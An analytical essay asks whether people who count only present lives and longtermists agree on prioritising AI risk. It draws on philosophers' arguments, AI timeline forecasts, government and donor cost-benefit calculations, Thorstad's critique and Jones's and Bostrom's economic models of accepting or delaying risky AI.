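# Do longtermist and near-termist priorities converge on reducing AI risk?

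## What is supposed to converge, and why would short timelines matter?

Effective altruism is a social movement whose members try to find and act on the ways to do the most good with their money or careers. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded it around 2010. It first focused on poverty in poor countries and the treatment of animals in factory farms. Over the next decade, much of the movement turned towards existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Most people who work on existential risk think AI is the largest source of it, because companies may build systems that outperform people at almost everything and then fail to control them.

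The usual reason for the turn was longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism makes it *the* key priority. Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so if things go well, nearly everyone who will ever live is yet to be born. In a thought experiment reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Ethics of existential risk*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill another 80 million. Parfit still thought the step from the first war to the second was much worse than the step from peace to the first, because extinction also prevents everyone who would have come later from existing.

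That judgement fits an impersonal view, on which the welfare of people who may never exist also counts. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only for people who exist anyway, so failing to create happy people is no loss and the extra 80 million deaths are the only difference that matters. Philosophers have debated these views since at least the 1970s. From 2022, several writers in effective altruism said that nobody needs to settle this debate before acting on AI risk, because the chance that AI will kill people alive today is reason enough to act.

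### Who would have to agree, and on what

A near-termist sets priorities by effects on people alive now or in the coming decades. Some do so because they hold a person-affecting view, while others care about future generations but distrust speculative estimates. In *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, writing from inside Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, compared two of its teams. The Global Health and Wellbeing team gave more weight to evidence and track record, and generally expected recognisable results within about ten years. The longtermist team worked on problems where key premises might stay unclear for decades. Karnofsky stopped calling the health team "near-termist" because the word wrongly suggested that the team's work did not value future generations.

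Still others put present injustice first. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (*Radical Philosophy*, 2023), the philosopher Alice Crary attacked longtermism and described it as an outgrowth of a philanthropic programme that had started with the poor and farmed animals.

A high enough chance of dying in an AI catastrophe ought to persuade someone with a person-affecting view to prioritise reducing AI risk, since the deaths alone are reason enough on that view. It is less persuasive to someone sceptical about the evidence, who will want to know how the probability was estimated. And it may not persuade someone who thinks the worst-off have a special claim on help, because an AI catastrophe threatens rich and poor alike.

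"Convergence" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that AI risk deserves far more effort than it gets. A government can test that claim with a cost-benefit analysis that uses the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. It can also mean, more demandingly, that AI risk is the best use of the next dollar or the next career. A donor can test that claim against a funding bar, the cost per life saved that a project must beat to be the donor's best choice. Charities in poor countries save lives cheaply, so a project that easily passes the government's test can still miss the donor's funding bar.

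Convergence can also mean that both camps want the same policies. This doesn't follow from agreement about importance, since two people can both think AI is the most important issue in the world and disagree about whether to slow its development. The following sections test these claims, starting with money, then the speed of AI development and the choice among AI problems.

### Ord's five grounds

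The idea that existential risk matters for several reasons predates the 2022 debate. Ord set out five in *The Precipice* (2020) and in a 2019 talk on the then-forthcoming book. One is the harm to everyone alive when the catastrophe strikes. Another, which inspires Ord most, is the loss of the future. A third concerns the past. Some 10,000 generations built up what people now enjoy, and a generation that let it all end would betray them. The fourth is virtue, since a humanity that gambles with its whole future lacks patience, prudence and wisdom. The fifth is cosmic significance, since Earth may hold the only intelligent life in the universe.

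Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century at roughly one in six, largely because of engineered pandemics, AI and unforeseen dangers. Humanity cannot survive many centuries at that level of risk. Ord hopes humanity will bring the risk down and keep it down. This is a form of the time of perils hypothesis, on which existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The longtermist case relies on this hypothesis because, if the risk stayed at one in six per century, surviving this century would give humanity only a few more on average. The case based on present lives does not depend on it.

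But showing that a catastrophe would be terrible on five counts doesn't show that preventing it should come first. The *Ethics of existential risk* entry draws this distinction because existential risk may be harder to reduce than, say, the suffering of farmed animals, and the size of the future may be what makes up for this. If we don't count the future, reducing existential risk may no longer be the priority. The arguments from the past, virtue and cosmic significance don't obviously restore that priority, because they don't specify how much a small cut in risk is worth compared with saving a child from malaria. Ord supports both kinds of work. The book's proceeds go to organisations that work on the long-term future, and donations from Ord's income go to global health.

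### The argument from present lives

Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in the movement, made the case in deliberately inflammatory terms in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He started from the Biological Anchors report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On that forecast, unaligned AI might kill anyone now under about 50, and everyone they know. Alexander thought this a far better opening than a discussion of what we owe to people in the year 30,000. It also draws objections to the claim that matters, that there is a high chance we all die soon.

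Alexander granted that the two outlooks can lead to different choices. Suppose you can either lift 1 billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a war that kills all 10 billion people, and that poverty is a tenth as bad as death. Someone who counts only present people would value each option at 100 million deaths averted, while a longtermist would strongly prefer to prevent the war. But Alexander argued that nobody is ever offered a certain way to lift a billion people out of poverty, and concluded from rough arithmetic on the cost of saving a life that real choices rarely depend on the difference between the outlooks.

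In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, simplified the argument further. Nanda argued that two premises are enough to justify the movement's main practical conclusions: AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within Nanda's lifetime, and biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. With 8 billion people alive, those minimum probabilities imply 80 million and 8 million expected deaths. Nanda's own estimate for AI was 10–20%. Nanda is sceptical of total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise the sum of welfare, if need be by adding happy people) and has some sympathy for person-affecting views, but said these views made no important difference to what to work on.

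Nanda called the two premises weird, thought newcomers were right to doubt them, and conceded that moral arguments about future people may matter much more for anyone who rejects them. Literal extinction is a very high bar, since it has to include Australian farmers and the crews of nuclear submarines. The case for a catastrophe that kills almost everyone is much stronger. The difference between those two outcomes matters a lot to a longtermist and less to Nanda. Nanda also allowed that someone could accept the whole argument and still reasonably rank climate change, global poverty or factory farming higher. This is consistent with the claim that AI risk deserves more effort, but not with the claim that it must be everyone's best use of the next dollar. The premises also cover only the size of the risk, not how much a given amount of work would reduce it, and Nanda states the belief that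 the work is tractable without arguing for it.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2022), in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, agreed that the dispute is about facts. If malaria researchers found a parasite likely to wipe out humanity within our lifetimes, they would need to persuade people that it existed, but they wouldn't need a philosophical argument. Yglesias also called the whole idea of prioritising "a little bit fake". A columnist soon runs out of useful things to say about AI, so Yglesias can write about it occasionally and still give a tenth of his subscription revenue to global health. But a foundation with a fixed budget, or a graduate choosing a career, can't avoid prioritising so easily.

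### MacAskill's reply

Replying in a comment under Alexander's post, MacAskill readily accepted the weakest form of convergence, that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. On whether the two camps agree about what is best to do, MacAskill said "maybe", but leaned towards no and warned that any such agreement is "very fragile". MacAskill's reasoning was that a movement should promote its goals rather than its current means. For example, people who are told to eat less meat for their health may swap beef for chicken, which does nothing for animals.

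MacAskill saw three ways the agreement could break down. First, people who joined out of fear of extinction might neglect other bad futures, such as one in which engineers solve the alignment problem and somebody uses AI to lock in poor values. MacAskill thought a large share of the future's expected value was at stake in such cases, and develops the point in later work. Second, the new supporters might notice how much a well-aligned AI could do for them personally, judge the risk small by comparison, and become accelerationists, who want AI sooner. Third, AI progress might slow and the near-term danger recede, in which case the new supporters might move on to other things and the people who had warned of the danger might lose their reputations.

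One commenter replied that even longtermists have to accept the arguments about AI before they will work on AI risk. The commenter considered this the hard part, and thought the philosophy of future people adds little once someone has done it. That seems right about recruitment in 2022, but it doesn't address MacAskill's worry about what the recruits would do when circumstances changed.

### How the forecasts have moved

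Circumstances did change, though in the opposite direction from MacAskill's third scenario. AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will match or exceed humans at most work, matter much more to near-termists than to longtermists. A longtermist loses nearly the same future whether the catastrophe comes in 2035 or 2100. For someone who counts only people alive now, a catastrophe in 2035 would take decades of life from most of them, but by 2100 most of them would already be dead. Shorter timelines therefore raise the near-termist's stakes towards the maximum, which is the remaining life of everyone alive. They also slightly weaken the sceptic's objection about evidence, because predictions about the 2030s can be checked within roughly the period over which Open Philanthropy's Global Health and Wellbeing team expected to see results.

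By February 2026 Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judged that the report's central date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" and put the live debate between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Alexander defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), which tracks individual forecasters, shows that almost all of them moved their dates later during 2025, and that everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates slightly earlier again in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

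Larger panels still give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May on a stricter milestone. AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it does. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047. Without that assumption, the date by which the experts' forecast reaches 50% is somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

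The panel's forecasts may be cautious. Its members expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already passed the three-hour mark.

Alexander's 2022 point holds even for the distant dates, since someone aged 30 in 2026 will be 38 in 2034, 54 in 2050 and 69 in 2065. But none of these forecasts gives the chance that the AI, once built, will kill anyone, so a near-termist who accepts short timelines still needs a separate argument for the danger. In the same survey, 57.5% of the experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

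### What the institutions changed and what they kept

Open Philanthropy changed how it labelled this work. In 2021, Karnofsky described its longtermist grants as judged by how much they raised the chance of a very long-lasting, positive future. The team that recruited people to such work was called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" and was later renamed. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, which carries the team's new name, gives its concern as events that could endanger billions of people, though it also mentions protecting the future of human civilisation. In *EA and Longtermism*, the team's leader, Claire Zabel (2023), argued in a personal capacity that longtermism was not the crux for saving the world.

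In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (2023), Barnes noticed the same shift across several organisations and mildly opposed it. Barnes thought it might bring more resources to longtermist causes, but at the expense of longtermist projects unrelated to catastrophes, the same projects MacAskill had expected the fear-of-death pitch to leave out.

The funder then narrowed its focus further towards AI. In its *AI Program Update* (2025), Open Philanthropy renamed its programme on risks from advanced AI "Navigating Transformative AI", but noted that the vast majority of the work still aimed to prevent catastrophe. Later that year the organisation became Coefficient Giving, which divided the old recruiting programme's work between an AI fund and a fund for global catastrophic risks. Zabel now leads its "Short Timelines Special Projects" team, which looks for projects that would be especially useful if transformative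 AI arrives soon.

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, went furthest. An early episode of its podcast was titled *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters more than anything else*. In March 2025 the charity published *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, which said it would put its proactive effort into helping the arrival of AGI go well. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have guessed five years before, and that there was little time before laws and norms became fixed. It planned to do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI.

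This was a change of emphasis, since 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 and said its values had not changed. Its goal was still to do the most good for others "over the long term", and it listed concern for future generations among the ideas still useful for the problems AGI would bring. So when 80,000 Hours concludes that most of the very best careers now involve AGI, it is judging from an impartial, long-run standpoint, and its conclusion is no evidence that a near-termist would agree.

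The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and supports its local groups, declined to follow. In *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (2024), its new chief executive, Zach Robinson, insisted that effective altruism is neither AI safety nor longtermism. He kept future generations among those who deserve impartial concern, along with animals and people in poor countries. He also noted that some people who work on global catastrophes justify it by present lives alone. AI safety would still continue to get the most attention of any cause. At the centre's main conferences in 2023, existential risk took up 64% of the main-stage sessions devoted to a particular cause. After the 80,000 Hours announcement, the centre said that its approach had not changed.

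MacAskill observed in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses. A student who joins an AI safety group may take up work on AI risk without having to decide how much future generations matter.

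## Is reducing AI risk worth the money if only people alive today count?

A government can also act on AI risk without deciding how much future generations matter. Shulman and Thornley work through the cost-benefit test for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). They think the usual longtermist argument would justify too much, because a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny cuts in risk, which voters wouldn't accept.

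### The government's test

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from Ord's estimates for the coming century: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of catastrophe over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

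They propose a suite of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They consider this a low bar, since the suite would need to prevent a catastrophe in only one of 1,000 possible worlds. World population will stay under 9 billion, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people gives each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying. The suite would therefore cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million.

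The US Department of Transportation's lowest value of a statistical life is $7 million, so those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the government pays now and may not get the benefit for ten years, Shulman and Thornley discount it to $646 billion. They use a rate of 7% a year, the higher of the two that the White House's regulatory office tells agencies to use. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion, and the suite still passes the cost-benefit test. These estimates use cautious assumptions. With the risk reduction that Shulman and Thornley expect (0.5 percentage points), the department's main value of a life ($11.8 million) and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

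Nearly all of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs is for defence against pandemics, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much of the risk reduction comes from that $10 billion. They can defend the pandemic measures separately, because pandemics as bad as COVID-19 happen about once a century and preventing those would be worth the money, but there is no comparable record of AI disasters.

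Still, $10 billion is cheap by this standard. If cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, the AI work needs to cut it by only about 1 in 65,000 to pay for itself. Anyone who takes AI risk seriously will find a cut of that size easy to believe, though nobody has measured it.

Shulman and Thornley conclude that longtermists should ask governments to do no more than cost-benefit analysis supports. They think a policy based on that analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. It would leave out goods that do little for present people, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, and they think governments should fund those only as far as present citizens are willing to pay.

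### How much should a country spend on AI alone?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much a selfish population should pay to make it safer. Jones had studied the separate question of whether AI's benefits justify the risk in 2024. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita.

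In Jones's model, a person divides income between consumption and safety, and gets to enjoy the rest of life only if there is no catastrophe. The best share of income to spend on safety, *s*, satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

Here δ is the risk of extinction, *V* is the value of the person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, and η is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If the person's remaining life is valued at $10 million and yearly consumption is $56,000, *V* is about 180. With a 1% risk and an η of just 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

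The full model lets η vary, since the first dollars do more good than later ones. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and the danger arrives after ten years. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation the size of the present one, the best share rises to 29.5%.

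Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with random ones, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. On average, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1%. In 33.1% of the runs, the best share was zero, because the risk was so small, or so hard to reduce, that even the first dollar bought too little safety to be worth spending.

These percentages are a problem because the model seems to count only one year of sacrifice when people make ten. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years uses up almost 1.6 years of income and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values a life ten years from now at roughly 120 years of consumption, so that reduction is worth only 0.4 years. If we count all ten years of spending, the best share to spend in the baseline drops to zero, and spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%.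 The simple formula is less affected by this correction. Its 1.8% becomes 0.18% of GDP a year, or around $50 billion a year for the United States, which is still far more than Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for the whole decade.

In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still says that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk. That may be right for someone who thinks the risk is well above 1%, and AI researchers in a survey Jones cites gave median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But the claim doesn't follow from the cautious assumptions that make the result striking.

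People may also be unwilling to spend as much as the calculations justify. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that the threat of extinction makes people more impatient. Parents can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but extinction would kill the children too. So the greater the threat, the weaker the incentive to invest in avoiding it, which might help explain why governments spend so little on prevention.

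### The donor's test

A donor can save a life for much less than $7 million. The philosopher David Thorstad, a prominent critic of longtermism, uses the charity evaluator GiveWell's 2021 estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save someone from dying of malaria (*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, 2023).

Shulman and Thornley are writing for governments, so comparing their suite with bed nets requires a rough calculation from their figures. A 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of 5 billion deaths saves 5 million expected lives worldwide. At $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, or 16 times the cost of saving one with bed nets. Even with the 0.5-point cut that they think more likely, each life costs $16,000. The suite is still very good value for the US government, but a donor who counts only present lives would do better to fund bed nets.

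The AI work might do better than the suite as a whole. At $5,000 per life, the charities would save 2 million lives with $10 billion, if they could absorb that much money. To match that, the AI work would have to cut the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500. This is about 26 times the cut it needs to pass the government's test. On Ord's figures, the AI risk for the decade is about 1%, so $10 billion would have to remove about a twenty-fifth of it. That doesn't seem absurd, but it can no longer be taken for granted.

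In 2022, Alexander calculated nearly the same threshold. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives, and saving that many through GiveWell's charities would cost about $30 million. Alexander thought that anyone with $30 million to spend on existential risk could probably do much better than one in a million. If he is right, spending on AI risk does more good than spending on malaria even without counting future people, but the conclusion depends entirely on that estimate.

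One rough estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum that year counted only people alive today. It assumed that AI risk was 10% and that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would remove a hundredth of that risk. The spending would then save 8 million expected lives for $3 billion, or $375 per life, compared with $4,500 per life for global health.

Reducing AI risk looks 12 times more cost-effective than bed nets on those numbers, but commenters gave two reasons to doubt this. Philanthropists will probably spend tens of billions of dollars on existential risk over the coming decades, and the later money might do 10 to 100 times less good than the first billion. That would raise the cost per life saved to between $3,750 and $37,500, so bed nets could easily be more cost-effective. The estimate also counts everyone alive today as a potential victim, but if a catastrophe comes late in the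 century, many of them will already have died of other causes.

Short timelines mostly deal with the second worry. As for the first, the field was still small in 2024. Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast Into AI Safety, later estimated that year's total spending on AI safety at about $180 million. A donor adding to that amount may still find cheap ways to reduce risk. But the comparison depends on the figure of a hundredth, which is still a guess.

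A near-termist may also care about animals alive today, which complicates the comparison. The same forum estimate put animal welfare work at $450 for the equivalent of one human life, too close to AI's $375 to rank one above the other. The research organisation Rethink Priorities built a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model in 2023, partly to check whether maximising expected value puts existential risk above everything else. The model estimates the effect of spending on projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk, and users can change the assumptions, including how much an animal's welfare counts relative to a human's.

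With weights for animals close to the organisation's own, only the least plausible existential risk project was ten times better than campaigns to get hens out of cages. The others ranged from about as good as those campaigns to ten times worse. Even with much lower weights for animals, many of the plausible projects were not ten times better. These results include future people and depend heavily on how long humanity lasts and how far it spreads, so counting only people alive today would make the existential risk projects look worse.

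The answer also depends on the donor's attitude to risk. Most AI projects will make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens, which gives donors who are averse to achieving nothing a reason to avoid them. But there is a reason to favour AI work if a donor mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes. Rethink Priorities called the 2023 model inadequate for definitive comparisons.

Rethink Priorities hasn't picked a single best area since. In May 2026 it launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among funds in all three areas and is based on research that also models time discounting (Rethink Priorities, 2026).

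### Thorstad's challenge

Thorstad argues that even people who do count the future have overrated work on existential risk. The central result, in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, comes from a simple model. Suppose each century of human life has the same value *v*, and each century brings the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

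Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. Our chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If we survive, we get this century's value, *v*, plus a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which add up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*.

Halving this century's risk is worth exactly as much whether that risk is 20% or 2%. A more dangerous world has more risk to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel out. Removing all of this century's risk would gain only one extra century's worth of value, which might be a great deal but isn't astronomical.

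Reducing extinction risk can be worth much more under the time of perils hypothesis, on which the risk is high now but will later fall. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% from then on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries of human life, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model. But if the high risk lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 centuries, because humanity will probably die out before the risk falls.

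Thorstad doubts that humanity will become much safer. Pessimists blame new technology for today's risk, and technology will presumably keep advancing. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds too little detail about how that would cut risk so sharply. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more carefully that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists worry mainly about technology. The paper sets aside the possibility that AI itself will protect us. Thorstad discussed that possibility in the October 2025 interview on Into AI Safety, objecting that it relies on a "singularity", in which AI improves at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses humans.

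But the near-termist case doesn't depend on any of this. If only the *P* people alive now count, the same cut in risk saves *frP* expected lives. Because the sum excludes later centuries, *r* doesn't drop out, and higher risk makes the near-termist case stronger.

*Three mistakes* also criticizes the longtermist case, and assumes for the sake of argument that adding happy people makes the world better. The first mistake is to confuse risk over the whole future with risk in one period. Nick Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives, assuming that humanity could last another billion years. Thorstad calculates that for humanity to have even a millionth of a percent chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to fall to between one and two in a million. Longtermists commonly put this century's risk at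 15–20%.

The second mistake is to ignore background risk, since people saved from one catastrophe may die in another. Thorstad reworked an estimate that biosecurity costs between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. If the total risk from all sources is 20% per century, and the spending reduces only this century's risk, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. Global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Background risk barely changes near-termist estimates, because few of the people saved would die in another catastrophe within a decade.

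The third mistake is to assume that people will fill whatever space they have. Fertility falls as countries get richer, and Thorstad cites a projection of only 20 to 30 billion more births, ever. If that's right, the two camps are much closer. Adding 30 billion future people to the 8 billion alive today multiplies the number of lives at stake by about five, which is well within the error of every cost estimate above.

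Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked whether leading longtermists had ever properly answered these points. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) offered one reply that December, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. In the post's example, there's a 10% chance that humanity could ever bring extinction risk close to zero, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us first. Together, these chances reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of 100, which hardly matters if the future might hold 10⁵² happy people. A commenter objected that the argument now depends on powerful AI eliminating all the other risks, which many funders won't believe.

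Thorstad had met this kind of reply before. In an interview with Pierson and Gibert, *#18 David Thorstad*, he described a strategy of "shedding zeros": longtermism can withstand each of his objections separately, but perhaps not all of them together. He explained on the forum that he doesn't give his own probability for the time of perils because he doesn't think his papers provide adequate grounds for one. Bentham's Bulldog's reply seems persuasive to anyone who maximises expected value and counts future people fully. But it shouldn't persuade a near-termist, because nearly all the value it defends belongs to people who don't exist yet.

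Thorstad has said much less about the case from present lives. He told Pierson and Gibert that some people now argue you needn't be a longtermist to worry about AI. He also distinguished whether work on existential risk is beneficial from whether it's the best thing to do, and suggested that preventing malaria may be worth more once the astronomical numbers are gone. He complained on Into AI Safety that effective altruists had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more away from saving lives at $5,000 each, and said that people who care so much about the marginal dollar need a very good justification for that.

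Thorstad's factual criticisms do threaten the near-termist case. He thinks existential risk is much lower than effective altruists believe, that they exaggerate the risk from AI most of all, and that the projects they fund don't do much to reduce it. He gives no figure of his own, but a lower risk would make the spending much harder to justify. If the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade is 0.1% rather than 1%, $10 billion would have to cut that risk by 40% to do as much good as bed nets.

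## Would people who count only present lives speed AI up or slow it down?

People who count only present lives may agree that AI safety deserves far more money and still want advanced AI sooner than a longtermist does, because people die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases and ageing that advanced AI might cure or slow. If it did, a year's delay would mean up to 62 million more deaths, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. For present people, the delay would then be worth it only if it cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points.

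Longtermists would accept a delay for a far smaller cut in risk than people who count only present lives. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. If humanity could last a billion years, a year's delay gives up a billionth of the future, so cutting the risk by one in a billion is enough to justify it. By the same reasoning, a cut of one percentage point justifies a delay of 10 million years, which would benefit nobody alive today.

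### Is faster growth worth the risk?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) weighs the danger of AI against the wealth it might bring. In its first model, consumption grows by 10% a year while society uses the AI, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and the AI adds 10%, so society should use it. But life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the risk then offsets the benefit of growth.

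How long society should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a total extinction risk of about 1 in 3. With stronger risk aversion (a coefficient of 2, where logarithmic utility has 1), welfare has a ceiling however rich people get. Society should then stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is about 4%.

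If the yearly risk is 2%, it is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption from the start, so society shouldn't use the AI at all under either assumption. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". The exact answers therefore don't matter much, but it matters that doubling the guessed risk can cut the time society should use the AI from 40 years to zero.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts the AI. With the stronger risk aversion, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% to raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. Even infinite consumption would raise that limit to only 7.1%, because of the ceiling on welfare. But if the AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 3, the limit rises from 1.9% to 26.5%.

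Longer life makes such a difference because the gain, like the loss from extinction, is in years of life, so the ceiling doesn't apply. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births. At that rate, a life with a 1% yearly chance of death has a present value of 50 years, and a life with a 0.5% chance has a present value of 67. A person would therefore break even by accepting a 25% chance of extinction in exchange for the longer life. Higher consumption accounts for the rest of the limit.

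Caring more about the future can make Jones's society accept more risk. With very little discounting, it should accept a risk of only about 3% for infinite consumption alone, but about 91% if the AI also halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too. This need not contradict *Astronomical Waste*, because Jones compares using AI now with never using it. If society can wait until AI is safer, later generations can have the longer lives without so large a risk, and Jones acknowledges that waiting may then be best.

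### How long should the living wait?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, took up the question of delay from a person-affecting view. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years. When launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy if

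(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left, the limit is 33%.

These figures also compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the death rate after it, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5% and *m*₁ at 0.07%. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the risk is down to about 19%. From a starting risk of 20% that takes only eight months, and from 50% it takes 9.4 years. If safety research makes no progress, waiting is pointless, and people should launch at once unless the risk is so high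 that they should never launch.

Bostrom then discounts later years, which makes the 1,400-year life less attractive and lengthens the best delay. The delay gets shorter if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, and longer again if each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. The table gives the best delay when safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year.

| Assumptions (each row adds to the one above) | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
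|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% yearly discount rate | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good afterwards | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The basic model probably overstates the harm of delay. Bostrom gets the 2.5% death rate by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, but most people die old. By his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.75% of people die each year. With that rate in the formula, people should wait until the risk is about 6%, which takes 11 years from a starting risk of 20%. The best wait would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be years rather than eight months.

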